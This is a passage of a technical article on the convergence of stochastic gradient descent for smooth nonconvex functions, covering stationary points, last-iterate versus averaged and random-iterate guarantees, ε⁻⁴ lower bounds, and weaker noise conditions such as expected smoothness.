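# Last-iterate convergence of stochastic gradient descent on smooth nonconvex functions

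## Stochastic gradient descent and approximate stationary points

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is an iterative method for minimising a function f of many variables when exact gradients cost too much to compute. It starts at a point x_1 and repeats the update

x_{t+1} = x_t − η_t g_t.

Here η_t > 0 is the step size (or learning rate), and g_t is the stochastic gradient, a random vector whose conditional mean given x_t is the true gradient ∇f(x_t). Practitioners usually run the method for a fixed number of steps T and keep the last iterate x_T. For nonconvex f, such as the training loss of a neural network, the standard theorems apply to other iterates.

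In machine learning, f is typically an average over a data set. For example, a toy spam filter with one parameter w gives an email containing z suspicious words the score s(wz), where s(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u) maps any number to between 0 and 1. The label y is 1 for spam and 0 otherwise, the loss on one email is (s(wz) − y)², and f(w) is the average loss. If the data set has two emails, (z, y) = (1, 1) and (z, y) = (2, 0), then at w = 0 the loss on the spam email has slope −0.25 and the loss on the other has slope 0.5, so f has slope 0.125. In the finite-data version of SGD that Weissmann describes in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026), each step draws one example uniformly at random and uses its gradient instead of computing the average. So g_t is −0.25 or 0.5 with equal probability, and 0.125 on average. With a step size of 0.1, SGD moves to w = 0.025 or w = −0.05, and the move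 to 0.025 increases f. Using one example saves little computation when there are two emails, but with a hundred million, a step takes a hundred-millionth of the computation of a full gradient.

Bounds on SGD depend on how fast the gradient can change, how far f can fall and how noisy g_t is. The function f is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, so ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y. The initial gap is Δ = f(x_1) − inf f, where inf f is the largest number that f never goes below. The noise variance σ² is an upper bound on the mean of ‖g_t − ∇f(x_t)‖². For the spam filter started at w = 0, f = 0.25 and inf f ≈ 0.227, so Δ ≈ 0.023. The variance of g_t at w = 0 is 0.375² ≈ 0.14.

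### Why the target is a small gradient

Finding a global minimum of a general smooth nonconvex function is infeasible in high dimension. Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017), in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I*, recall a theorem of Nemirovski and Yudin about algorithms that can query f and its derivatives at any point. In the worst case, such an algorithm needs a number of queries that grows at least like (1/ε)^d to get within ε of the infimum of an L-smooth function of d variables. With ε = 0.1 and d = 100, that is on the order of 10^100 queries. Aiming for a local minimum instead doesn't help much, since even testing whether a given point is a local minimum is intractable in general, as Arjevani, Carmon and colleagues (2019) note in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*.

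Finding a point with a small gradient, however, is tractable. A point x is ε-stationary if ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε, and gradient descent with exact gradients finds one in at most 2LΔ/ε² steps, regardless of the dimension.

However, a small gradient can mean several things. A point where the gradient is exactly zero, called a stationary point, can be a local minimum, a local maximum or a saddle. At the origin, x² has a minimum, −x² has a maximum and x² − y² has a saddle. Approximate stationarity guarantees even less. At w = 10, the slope of the spam filter's loss f is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, small enough to pass almost any test, yet f is about 0.5, more than double its minimum, which is over ten units away. The filter assigns such a high probability to its wrong answer that small changes to w make almost no difference to the loss.

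There are still reasons to care about stationary points. Carmon and colleagues cite proofs that in some problems, including phase retrieval and certain forms of matrix completion, all stationary points (or, in some cases, all those without a direction of negative curvature) are global minima or close to it. Gradient descent also tends to avoid saddles. Weissmann cites a theorem that exact gradient descent with small constant steps, started at a random point, avoids strict saddles (those with a direction of strictly negative curvature) with probability one under suitable regularity conditions. The theorem doesn't limit how long the method can stay near a saddle.

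Some convergence bounds concern the gradient norm and others its square, so anyone comparing papers has to check which is used. Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-Order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, require E‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ ε and reach it in O(1/ε²) steps. Arjevani and colleagues require E‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε, for which they credit Ghadimi and Lan with a bound of O(ΔLσ²/ε⁴) in the usual regime where ε ≤ σ. These are the same result, since a gradient norm of 0.1 is a squared norm of 0.01, and 0.1⁻⁴ and 0.01⁻² are both 10,000. *Demystifying the Myths and Legends of Non-Convex Convergence of SGD* (Dutta, Bergou and colleagues, 2023) uses both conventions, defining an ε-stationary point through the norm and then bounding the square in its theorems. Other papers fix the number of steps T and state a rate. For example, *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026)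 gives an average squared norm of order T^(−1/2), which corresponds to T^(−1/4) for the norm.

When x is random, a bound on the expected squared gradient norm implies a bound on the expected norm, because (E‖∇f(x)‖)² ≤ E‖∇f(x)‖². The converse can fail if rare runs end with very large gradients.

### Having, visiting and ending at an ε-stationary point

"SGD finds an ε-stationary point" can mean that a run passes through such a point or that it stops at one. Both require f to have an ε-stationary point. If f is L-smooth and bounded below, a short proof shows that it has one for every ε > 0.

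It begins with an inequality that optimisers call the descent lemma. For all x and y,

f(y) ≤ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + (L/2)‖y − x‖².

To prove it, integrate the gradient along the segment from x to y. A fraction r of the way along, the gradient differs from ∇f(x) by at most Lr‖y − x‖, and integrating r from 0 to 1 produces the factor 1/2. Now take y = x − ∇f(x)/L, a gradient step with step size 1/L. The middle term becomes −‖∇f(x)‖²/L and the last becomes ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L), which leaves

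f(x − ∇f(x)/L) ≤ f(x) − ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L).

A gradient step of size 1/L from x lowers f by at least ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L). Since f cannot drop below inf f, ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ 2L(f(x) − inf f). Any point whose value is within ε²/(2L) of the infimum is therefore ε-stationary, and such points exist by the definition of an infimum. This argument requires f to be bounded below. For example, f(x) = x is smooth but unbounded below, and its slope is 1 everywhere.

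The same inequality gives the step count for exact gradient descent. As long as the gradient norm exceeds ε, each step lowers f by more than ε²/(2L). The total fall is at most Δ, so this can happen fewer than 2LΔ/ε² times. Hollender and Zampetakis (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Non-Convex Optimization*, build on this argument to prove that finding an ε-stationary point in two or more dimensions is complete for PLS, a class of search problems in which a solution must exist because some quantity cannot keep falling forever. (Their sketch of the argument puts the drop per step at ε²/L, twice what the lemma gives, but this changes only the constant.) Unless every problem in PLS can be solved in polynomial time, no algorithm finds such a point in time polynomial in log(LB/ε), where B is a bound on |f|. This logarithm is roughly the number of digits of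 accuracy.

Existence doesn't actually need smoothness. Ekeland (1979), in *Nonconvex Minimization Problems*, shows that any differentiable function bounded below has, for every ε > 0, a point v with f(v) ≤ inf f + ε and ‖∇f(v)‖ ≤ ε. This follows from his variational principle, which supplies a point v satisfying that bound on f(v) and also

f(w) ≥ f(v) − ε‖w − v‖ for all w.

In words, moving a distance d from v lowers f by at most εd. Applying the inequality to a short step in the direction −∇f(v), dividing by the step length and letting that length go to zero gives ‖∇f(v)‖ ≤ ε. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Ekeland variational principle* describes the idea as perturbing f slightly so that the perturbed function attains its minimum even when f does not. If f is also L-smooth, every point whose value is close enough to the infimum has a small gradient. Without smoothness, a nearly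 minimal point may lie on the side of a tiny steep ripple, and Ekeland's theorem guarantees only that some nearly minimal point has a small gradient.

None of this produces an exact stationary point, and there may not be one. The function e^−x is positive, its infimum is 0, and its slope −e^−x is never zero, yet every x ≥ ln(1/ε) is ε-stationary. Ekeland's theorem applies to this function, but the descent lemma does not, because its curvature is unbounded as x → −∞ and so it is not L-smooth. The logistic loss ln(1 + e^−x) is L-smooth with L = 1/4, and it also decreases toward 0 as x → ∞ without having a stationary point. Gradient descent on it keeps moving right, so the gradients tend to zero while the iterates diverge. Nonconvex theory is therefore mostly about whether ‖∇f(x_t)‖ becomes small, and leaves open whether x_t converges.

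SGD can visit an ε-stationary point without ending at one, whereas exact gradient descent started at a stationary point never leaves it. The spam filter's loss f has its minimum near w = −0.365, where the slopes of the two emails' losses are about −0.286 and 0.286 and cancel. Each SGD step uses only one of these slopes, so with step size 0.1, a step from the exact minimum moves w by about 0.029, to a point where the slope of f is about 0.009. With ε = 0.001, the run is then ε-stationary at step t but not at step t + 1.

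Classical theory shows that stochastic gradient descent visits an approximate stationary point, in expectation, by bounding the average squared gradient norm over the run. Ending at such a point is harder to guarantee, and no number of steps fixed in advance is enough for all L-smooth functions.

### What a run returns

The guarantee therefore depends on which point the user chooses as the output. The last iterate x_T requires no extra computation and is what people use. The best iterate, the one with the smallest gradient norm, is ε-stationary if any iterate is, but Ghadimi and Lan point out that it is hard to identify because the algorithm has access only to noisy gradients, not to the exact values of ‖∇f(x_t)‖. On a finite data set, one could compute these values with a full pass over the data at every iterate, but SGD is meant to avoid such passes.

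Their own solution is to return a random iterate x_R, with the index R drawn independently of how the run goes. With a constant step size the draw is uniform, so E‖∇f(x_R)‖² equals the average of E‖∇f(x_t)‖² over the run, and any bound on that average applies to x_R. This is convenient for proofs but odd in practice, since on average it discards half of the computation. Dutta and colleagues give the example of training ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection, which takes roughly 600,000 iterations. The best-iterate theorem guarantees a small expected gradient at one of those iterates but gives no reason to prefer the last.

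The remaining candidate is the averaged point, (x_1 + … + x_T)/T, which plays a large part in convex optimisation. For nonconvex functions, the gradient at this point can be large even when the average gradient over the run is small. Let f(x) = −cos x, which is 1-smooth with minima at 0 and 2π. If a run spends three quarters of its steps near 0 and the rest near 2π, the gradient is close to zero at every step. But the averaged point is close to π/2, where the slope of f reaches its maximum of 1.

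### Senses of convergence and Robbins–Monro step sizes

Since x_t is random, "the gradient becomes small" also needs a precise meaning. A bound in expectation controls E‖∇f(x_t)‖ or E‖∇f(x_t)‖², averaged over all possible runs. A high-probability bound allows a stated chance of failure. Ghadimi and Lan define an (ε, Λ)-solution as a random point x with ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − Λ. Almost sure convergence means that, with probability one, ‖∇f(x_t)‖ tends to zero as a run continues indefinitely.

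Markov's inequality turns an expectation bound into a probability bound. If E‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ εΛ, then ‖∇f(x)‖² exceeds ε with probability at most Λ. A method that needs O(1/ε²) steps to reach E‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ ε therefore needs O(1/(εΛ)²) steps for this guarantee. Ghadimi and Lan run SGD several times and pick from a short list of outputs, which for small ε replaces the factor 1/Λ² with log(1/Λ).

Neither convergence in expectation nor almost sure convergence implies the other. Suppose the squared gradient norm at step t were 1 with probability 1/t and 0 otherwise, independently at each step. Its expectation would tend to zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so with probability one the squared norm would equal 1 infinitely often. If it were instead t² with probability 1/t² and 0 otherwise, it would be 0 from some step onward on almost every run, while its expectation stayed at 1. An almost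 sure theorem also describes only the limit, so it gives no guarantee for a run that stops at a particular step T, such as 600,000.

Almost sure results usually assume Robbins–Monro step sizes, which satisfy

Σ η_t = ∞ and Σ η_t² < ∞.

If the step sizes had a finite sum and the gradients were bounded, SGD could travel only a limited distance and might stop where the gradient is not zero. Requiring Σ η_t² to be finite bounds the variance of the accumulated noise terms η_t(g_t − ∇f(x_t)), which is at most σ² Σ η_t². The schedule η_t = c/t^a satisfies both conditions when 1/2 < a ≤ 1. A constant step size fails the second condition, and so does c/√t, because its squares sum to a multiple of the harmonic series, which diverges.

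The name comes from Robbins and Monro's *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (1951), which presents a procedure for finding the root of an unknown monotone function from noisy measurements. If the unknown function is the derivative of f, this procedure is SGD in one dimension. Robbins and Monro took 1/n as the model schedule and proved convergence in mean square, which implies that the probability of being far from the root tends to zero. Blum proved almost sure convergence under the two conditions above in 1954.

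## The classical guarantee for the average, best or random iterate

Blum's theorem applies in the limit of infinitely many steps. For a run of T steps, the standard result bounds the average squared gradient norm of the iterates. Ghadimi and Lan proved it for L-smooth nonconvex functions that are bounded below, assuming bounded variance, meaning that a single constant σ² bounds the noise variance at every point. The derivation below uses a constant step size η ≤ 1/L.

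### Deriving the bound

Apply the descent lemma to a single SGD step, from x_t to x_{t+1} = x_t − ηg_t:

f(x_{t+1}) ≤ f(x_t) − η⟨∇f(x_t), g_t⟩ + (Lη²/2)‖g_t‖².

Now average over the noise in g_t while holding x_t fixed. The mean of g_t is ∇f(x_t), so the inner product averages to ‖∇f(x_t)‖². The mean of ‖g_t‖² is ‖∇f(x_t)‖² plus the variance of the noise, which is at most σ². Therefore

E[f(x_{t+1}) | x_t] ≤ f(x_t) − η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇f(x_t)‖² + Lη²σ²/2.

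The gradient lowers f by an amount of order η, and the noise raises it by an amount of order η², so small steps favour descent. Since η ≤ 1/L, the factor 1 − Lη/2 is at least 1/2. Averaging over x_t as well and rearranging gives

(η/2) E‖∇f(x_t)‖² ≤ E f(x_t) − E f(x_{t+1}) + Lη²σ²/2.

There is one such inequality for each t from 1 to T. When they are added up, the values of f cancel in pairs and leave f(x_1) − E f(x_{T+1}), where x_{T+1} is the point that one more step would reach. This difference is at most Δ. Dividing by ηT/2 gives

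(1/T) Σ E‖∇f(x_t)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + Lησ².

*Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* labels 2Δ/(ηT) the optimisation error and Lησ² the noise floor. A longer run reduces the optimisation error but leaves the noise floor where it is. A smaller step size lowers the floor and slows the descent. The two terms are equal when η = √(2Δ/(LTσ²)), which is of order 1/√T, and their sum is then σ√(8LΔ/T). (This needs T ≥ 2LΔ/σ², so that η ≤ 1/L.) The sum drops to ε² once

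T ≥ 8LΔσ²/ε⁴,

and this is where the ε⁻⁴ rate comes from. With exact gradients, σ = 0 and η = 1/L, and the bound reproduces the 2LΔ/ε² steps of gradient descent.

The best η depends on Δ, L and σ, which users rarely know. If η is k times too large or too small, but still at most 1/L, the bound grows only by the constant factor (k + 1/k)/2, which is about 5 for a tenfold error.

In the spam filter example from the previous section, the curvature of the loss never exceeds 0.4 and the noise variance never exceeds 0.2, so we can take L = 0.4 and σ² = 0.2. The value of Δ is about 0.023. For T = 10,000, the best step size is about 0.0076. The optimisation error and the noise floor are then about 0.0006 each, so the average squared slope is at most 0.0012. This corresponds to a typical slope of at most 0.035, compared with 0.125 at the starting point.

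Guaranteeing a typical slope of 0.01 takes about 1.5 million steps, and 0.001 takes about 15 billion. Exact gradient descent needs about 180 and 18,000 steps for the same two targets. If the step size stays at 0.1, the noise floor is 0.008, and the bound on the typical slope never falls below 0.09, however long the run.

### Where the last iterate drops out

The bound on the average of E‖∇f(x_t)‖² over the iterates also gives guarantees for the best and random iterates. The smallest term is at most the average, so some index t has E‖∇f(x_t)‖² no larger than the bound. The expected squared gradient norm at the best iterate of each run is also at most the bound, and at a uniformly drawn iterate it equals the average.

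The last iterate has an inequality of its own before the summation:

(η/2) E‖∇f(x_T)‖² ≤ E f(x_T) − E f(x_{T+1}) + Lη²σ²/2.

To show that the gradient at x_T is small, we would need to know that f barely falls in the step after x_T. Adding the inequalities loses this information because the sum limits only the total fall over the run, and a single steep step accounts for very little of that total. In the 10,000-step example, a step from a point where the slope is 0.125 lowers f by only about 0.0001 and adds less than 0.000002 to the average squared slope. The bound therefore allows the run to end at a point as steep as its starting point.

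The same inequalities also bound the expected squared gradient norm at x_T, but this bound does not shrink as T grows. Adding only the first T − 1 of them shows that, with the step size chosen above, E f(x_T) is at most 2Δ above inf f. Since ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ 2L(f(x) − inf f), this gives E‖∇f(x_T)‖² ≤ 4LΔ. For the spam filter, the bound is 0.037, more than double the squared gradient norm at the starting point.

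Gradients can grow even without noise. Diakonikolas and Wang (2021) point out in *Potential Function-based Framework for Making the Gradients Small* that moving downhill through a region where f is concave makes the slope steeper, so for nonconvex f they aim only to make the average or minimum gradient small. For example, suppose gradient descent on f(x) = −cos x starts at x = 3.1, just short of the maximum at π, with step size 1. The slopes at the first six points are 0.04, 0.08, 0.17, 0.33, 0.61 and 0.95. The function value falls at every step, but a run that stops at the sixth point ends with a slope more than twenty times the initial one. Three steps later the slope is below 0.001.

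Drori and Shamir (2021) prove in *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points with Stochastic Gradient Descent* that no T fixed in advance guarantees a small gradient at x_T for all smooth functions, so a better derivation would not extend the classical guarantee to the last iterate.

### Stopping at a random time

Ghadimi and Lan's random iterate is in one sense a last iterate, because their algorithm draws the index R before the run starts, takes SGD steps until it reaches x_R, and returns that point. The user could equally well run all T steps and then pick x_R from the trajectory.

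The two procedures are equivalent only if the step sizes do not depend on R, though they may depend on T. Suppose the user draws R = 3,000 and then sets η in proportion to 1/√3,000, or lets the step size decay to zero at step 3,000. The run then follows a different trajectory from the T-step run that the theorem covers, so the guarantee for x_R no longer applies, even though the user drew R at random.

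With step sizes that vary but ignore R, Ghadimi and Lan draw index t with probability proportional to η_t(2 − Lη_t), and prove

E‖∇f(x_R)‖² ≤ (2Δ + Lσ² Σ η_t²) / Σ η_t(2 − Lη_t),

provided every η_t is below 2/L. For small steps these probabilities are nearly proportional to η_t, so a decreasing schedule favours early iterates. If η_t is proportional to 1/√t and T = 10,000, the last iterate has about a hundredth of the weight of the first. The iterate that users keep is the one that counts least in the bound.

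With constant steps, at most a tenth of the iterates can have an expected squared gradient norm more than ten times the average. In the spam-filter example, the expected squared norm can exceed 0.012 at no more than 1,000 of the 10,000 iterates. The function f and the starting point determine which iterates these are, and x_T may be one of them.

### Choosing among several candidates

The best iterate can be identified from noisy gradients, but this takes many extra samples. Averaging K stochastic gradients at one point leaves an error with variance σ²/K, so recognising a gradient of norm ε takes on the order of σ²/ε² samples. A run has on the order of 1/ε⁴ iterates, so checking them all takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples. Picking the smallest of so many noisy estimates also favours points whose estimates happen to be too low.

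Ghadimi and Lan's two-phase method avoids most of this computation by comparing only a few points. It first runs SGD S times from the same start and keeps one random iterate from each run. By Markov's inequality, each candidate's squared gradient norm is at most twice the bound on its mean with probability at least 1/2. The probability that all S candidates miss this target is at most 2^(−S). The method then averages fresh stochastic gradients at each candidate and returns the one with the smallest estimated gradient norm.

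For a failure probability Λ of 1%, eight runs are enough, whereas the Markov bound for a single run multiplies the number of steps by 10,000. The second phase needs on the order of 1/ε² samples, which is few compared with the runs when ε is small. This number grows faster than 1/Λ as Λ shrinks, unless large noise values are sufficiently rare. If the mean of exp(‖g_t − ∇f(x_t)‖²/σ²) is at most e, the dependence on 1/Λ becomes logarithmic.

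### Why SGD needs ε⁻⁴ steps

Drori and Shamir show in their Theorem 2 that SGD cannot improve on the ε⁻⁴ rate for L-smooth functions when the stochastic gradients have bounded variance. The theorem covers step sizes that depend on the norms and inner products of past iterates and stochastic gradients, as in common adaptive methods. The output can be any non-negative linear combination of the iterates, with coefficients that may depend on the same quantities. For each such method, they construct a function whose gradient is the same at every iterate and at the output, with squared norm about (σ/2)√(LΔ/T) for large T.

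In the construction, f has a constant slope G along one coordinate. At each step, the noise moves the iterate a distance ησ along a coordinate that no earlier step has touched. Along that coordinate, f rises from one flat stretch to another that is Lη²σ²/16 higher, so the noise makes the iterate climb without changing the gradient. Each step gains ηG² from the slope and gives back Lη²σ²/16. Even with the best η, the net fall per step is only 4G⁴/(Lσ²). Over T steps this adds up to Δ when G² = (σ/2)√(LΔ/T). (A further correction keeps f bounded below and hardly matters for large T.)

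If we keep the factor 1 − Lη/2 in the upper bound instead of replacing it with 1/2, the bound becomes about σ√(2LΔ/T). The upper and lower bounds on the squared norm then differ by a factor of only 2√2.

Plain SGD can be just as slow on convex functions. Theorem 4 gives a lower bound for convex quadratic functions with Gaussian noise, in a dimension that grows roughly in proportion to T. It covers constant step sizes, schedules of the form a/(b + t^θ), and steps of at most 1/L whose sum is at most of order √T/L. With high probability, every iterate has a squared gradient norm of at least order min{LΔ, σ²}/√T, so reaching a gradient norm of ε again takes at least order ε⁻⁴ steps.

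The proof uses two parabolas. If the step sizes sum to too little, SGD fails on a very shallow parabola, whose minimum is too far away to reach in time. If the step sizes are larger, it fails on a steep one, where noise keeps the iterates away from the minimum. These failures correspond to the optimisation error and the noise floor in the upper bound. The theorem applies only to the iterates themselves, and more complicated algorithms for convex functions need only about ε⁻² steps.

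Theorem 3 also assumes that the Hessian of f, its matrix of second derivatives, is ρ-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most ρ times the distance moved. For SGD without averaging, Drori and Shamir construct a function on which every iterate has a squared gradient norm of at least (σ/2)(ρΔ²/(T − 1)²)^(1/3), so the method needs on the order of ε⁻³ steps. This result is weaker than Theorem 4, whose quadratics have constant Hessians, but it allows adaptive step sizes, even ones that use exact Hessians. However, its Δ bounds how far f falls along the run, and Drori and Shamir could not extend the result to a bound on f(x_1) − inf f.

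### Lower bounds for every algorithm

Arjevani and colleagues prove that any randomised algorithm, not just SGD, needs at least cΔLσ²/ε⁴ stochastic gradients in the worst case to reach E‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε, where c is a universal constant. This holds even if the algorithm is also given exact function values. SGD is therefore optimal up to a constant under these assumptions.

Arjevani and colleagues' hard function is a chain of about LΔ/ε² coordinates, and its gradient stays large until the algorithm has moved along all of them. An exact gradient reveals at most one new coordinate at a time. The stochastic gradient includes the new coordinate's entry only with a probability of order ε²/σ², and scales it up when it does so that the mean is correct. Finding each coordinate therefore takes on the order of σ²/ε² queries, and the whole chain takes on the order of LΔσ²/ε⁴. To stop an algorithm from guessing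 the coordinates, they rotate the chain at random in a space whose dimension is polynomial in 1/ε.

A stronger assumption about the noise makes faster algorithms possible. Mean-squared smoothness requires E‖g(x, z) − g(y, z)‖² ≤ L̄²‖x − y‖² for all x and y, where g(x, z) is the stochastic gradient at x computed from the random example z. This means that the gradients of one example at two nearby points are close on average. The spam filter satisfies this condition because the loss on each email has bounded curvature. Variance-reduction methods such as SPIDER and SNVRG use the assumption by evaluating the gradient of the same example at two points, and they reach a rate of ε⁻³. Arjevani and colleagues prove that this rate is also optimal.

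SGD itself does not benefit from mean-squared smoothness. In Drori and Shamir's Theorem 4, the noise does not depend on x, so this condition holds, yet SGD still needs ε⁻⁴ steps.

The rates have not changed since. *Composite Online-to-Nonconvex Conversion with Optimal Oracle Complexity* (2026) still lists ε⁻⁴ under bounded variance and ε⁻³ when mean-squared smoothness also holds. *Lower Bounds and Proximally Anchored SGD for Non-Convex Minimization Under Unbounded Variance* (2026) drops the bounded-variance assumption, which lets it build harder chains.

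### Reaching ε⁻³·⁵ with a different output

If the Hessian is Lipschitz, SGD can lead to a good point sooner if the user changes the stopping rule and the output. Fang, Lin and Zhang (2019), in *Sharp Analysis for Nonconvex SGD Escaping from Saddle Points*, prove a rate of ε⁻³·⁵, up to logarithmic factors in 1/ε and the dimension. They use a step size of order ε^1.5 and draw a ball with radius of order ε^0.5 around the starting point. Whenever an iterate leaves the ball, they centre a new ball on it and restart the step count. Once about ε⁻² consecutive steps stay inside one ball, they stop and return the average of those iterates.

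With high probability there are at most about ε^−1.5 balls, because f has typically fallen by an amount of order ε^1.5 when the iterate leaves a ball. Each ball accounts for at most about ε^−2 steps, so the total number of steps is of order ε^−3.5.

Averaging is safe here because all the iterates lie close together, unlike in the earlier example of a run split between two valleys of −cos x. If the Hessian is ρ-Lipschitz, the gradient at the average iterate differs from the average of the gradients by at most order ρ times the squared radius of the region containing the iterates. This bound is of order ε.

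Fang and colleagues also require more of the noise, whose norm must be at most σ with probability one, or have comparably light tails, and which must be "dispersive". Roughly, dispersive noise lands in any given slab of thickness σ/(4√d), in d dimensions, with probability at most 1/4. Gaussian noise and uniform noise in a ball both qualify. If the natural noise is not dispersive, the user can add Gaussian noise at occasional steps. The dispersive noise pushes the iterates off saddles, so the output has no direction of strongly negative curvature, a condition that ε-stationarity does not require.

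The quadratics in Drori and Shamir's Theorem 4 have constant Hessians and Gaussian noise, yet SGD with the usual step-size schedules needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ steps before any iterate has gradient norm at most ε. Fang and colleagues' faster rate therefore depends on averaging and does not carry over to the last iterate.

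## Expected smoothness and weaker noise assumptions

The classical guarantee assumes bounded variance, but this assumption fails on some simple problems. Let f_1(x) = x² and f_2(x) = 0, and suppose SGD samples one of the two with equal probability at each step. Their average is f(x) = x²/2, which has gradient x, while the stochastic gradient is either 2x or 0. The noise is x or −x, so its variance is x², which exceeds any constant σ² once |x| > σ.

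Least-squares regression has the same problem. The gradient of each example's squared error grows in proportion to the parameters, at a different rate for each example, so the differences between these gradients grow too. The spam filter avoids this only because the function s flattens out, which keeps both slopes bounded.

One way around the difficulty is to assume that the variance of the stochastic gradients stays bounded along the run. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent for Nonconvex Learning without Bounded Gradient Assumptions*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2019) object that this bound depends on the path the run takes, so users can hardly check it in advance. A better assumption would follow from properties of f and of the sampling.

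### Which assumption implies which

The usual alternatives to bounded variance all bound E‖g_t‖², the mean squared norm of the stochastic gradient given x_t. Bounded variance can be written the same way, as E‖g_t‖² ≤ ‖∇f(x_t)‖² + σ².

Bounded gradients, E‖g_t‖² ≤ G², is a stronger assumption than bounded variance. It rules out f(x) = x²/2 even when the gradients are exact.

Strong growth requires E‖g_t‖² ≤ α‖∇f(x_t)‖² for some constant α. The pair of losses x² and 0 satisfies it with α = 2, because the mean squared gradient is 2x² and ‖∇f(x)‖² is x². Strong growth neither implies bounded variance nor follows from it. It forces the noise to vanish wherever ∇f is zero, so the gradient of every example's loss must also be zero there. The spam filter violates this condition because its two losses have nonzero, opposite gradients at the minimum of f.

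The relaxed growth condition adds a constant to the strong growth bound: E‖g_t‖² ≤ α‖∇f(x_t)‖² + β. Bounded variance and strong growth each imply it. So does a bound on "gradient confusion", which requires the inner product of any two examples' gradients to be at least −c. For n examples, the confusion bound implies relaxed growth with α = n and β = c(n − 1).

Expected smoothness, also called the ABC condition, is weaker still. Khaled and Richtárik (2020), in *Better Theory for SGD in the Nonconvex World*, define it as

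E‖g_t‖² ≤ 2A(f(x_t) − inf f) + B‖∇f(x_t)‖² + C

for some constants A, B, C ≥ 0. The new term lets the noise grow with the height of f above its infimum, even where f is flat. They adapted the condition from one that Gower, Loizou and colleagues (2019), in *SGD: General Analysis and Improved Rates*, used mainly for convex problems. That version refers to a minimiser of f, which a nonconvex function may lack.

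| Assumption | Upper bound on E‖g_t‖² | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded gradients | G² | 0 | 0 | G² |
| Bounded variance | ‖∇f(x_t)‖² + σ² | 0 | 1 | σ² |
| Strong growth | α‖∇f(x_t)‖² | 0 | α | 0 |
| Relaxed growth | α‖∇f(x_t)‖² + β | 0 | α | β |
| Non-negative L-smooth losses | 2L f(x_t) | L | 0 | 2L inf f |

The last row is the assumption of Lei and colleagues in the smooth case, which concerns the losses themselves and not the noise.

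Khaled and Richtárik show that expected smoothness is strictly weaker than relaxed growth, using a function f that equals x²/2 for |x| < 1 and |x| − 1/2 for |x| ≥ 1. They add √|x| or −√|x| to the gradient with equal probability, so E‖g_t‖² = 1 + |x| for |x| ≥ 1. Relaxed growth fails because it would bound E‖g_t‖² by a multiple of the squared slope plus a constant, and the slope never exceeds 1. Expected smoothness holds with A = 1/2, B = 0 and C = 2 because f also grows like |x|. They present the problem as an average of two functions, but each function decreases without bound in one direction.

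Relaxed growth can also fail when both functions are smooth and non-negative. Let f_1(x) = x² and f_2(x) = x²(1 + sin(4 ln|x|)), with f_2(0) = 0. Their average f has local minima at x ≈ 2.77, 13.3, 64 and so on, each about 4.8 times the previous one. At these points f_1 and f_2 have slopes 2x and −2x, so ∇f = 0 while E‖g_t‖² = 4x². Since 4x² grows without bound along these minima, relaxed growth fails for every α and β. However, f = 0.6x² at these points, so E‖g_t‖² grows only in proportion to f.

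### Finite sums satisfy expected smoothness

Expected smoothness holds automatically for an average f of n functions f_1, …, f_n if each f_i is L-smooth and bounded below and SGD samples them uniformly. The proof applies the earlier inequality ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ 2L(f(x) − inf f) to each f_i separately:

E‖g_t‖² = (1/n) Σ ‖∇f_i(x_t)‖² ≤ (2L/n) Σ (f_i(x_t) − inf f_i).

The average of the f_i(x_t) is f(x_t). Adding and subtracting inf f therefore gives

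E‖g_t‖² ≤ 2L(f(x_t) − inf f) + 2L(inf f − (1/n) Σ inf f_i).

This is expected smoothness with A = L, B = 0 and C = 2L(inf f − (1/n) Σ inf f_i). C cannot be negative, because f never falls below the average of the infima of the f_i. It is zero if a single point minimises every f_i, and it grows as the f_i become harder to minimise at the same point.

For f_1(x) = x² and f_2(x) = 0, the larger smoothness constant is 2 and all the infima are 0, so A = 2 and C = 0. The condition becomes E‖g_t‖² ≤ 4f(x_t) = 2x_t², which holds with equality.

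In other cases the constants can be loose. The spam filter's two losses have infimum 0 and curvature at most about 0.62, and inf f ≈ 0.227, so C ≈ 0.28. At the minimum of f, E‖g_t‖² is only 0.082.

Khaled and Richtárik found a similar gap when they ran 500 steps of SGD on a logistic regression problem with a nonconvex penalty and 32,561 examples. Their theory predicted 2A = 9 and C = 0.994, while a least-squares fit to the gradients measured along the run gave 10.09 and 0.373. The fit had a mean squared error of 0.41, modestly better than the 0.57 for relaxed growth. A fit to one run can't show that the inequality holds everywhere.

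The same argument covers other ways of sampling. If each step averages τ examples drawn uniformly with replacement, A and C shrink by a factor of τ and B becomes 1 − 1/τ. Drawing examples with probability proportional to their smoothness constants L_i, and rescaling the gradients to keep the mean correct, replaces the largest L_i in A by the average. For the pair x² and 0, this rule always picks x² and halves its gradient, which removes the noise. Expected smoothness also covers the noise from compressing gradients that machines send to each other, if the compression is unbiased and its mean squared error is at most a fixed multiple of the gradient's squared norm.

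### The changed recursion

The derivation now starts as it did under bounded variance, with the descent lemma for one step, but uses expected smoothness to bound E‖g_t‖². Write δ_t = E f(x_t) − inf f for the expected gap at step t, so that δ_1 = Δ. If LBη ≤ 1, then

δ_{t+1} ≤ (1 + LAη²)δ_t − (η/2) E‖∇f(x_t)‖² + LCη²/2.

Under bounded variance, A = 0 and the factor in front of δ_t is 1. When A > 0, the noise can increase the gap by an amount proportional to the gap itself, and this growth compounds.

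Such growth can happen in a single step. In the example with infinitely many local minima, a step from one of them moves x to (1 − 2η)x or (1 + 2η)x. For small η, this raises f on average by about 13η² times its value, and because the gradient is zero at a local minimum, no first-order decrease offsets the rise.

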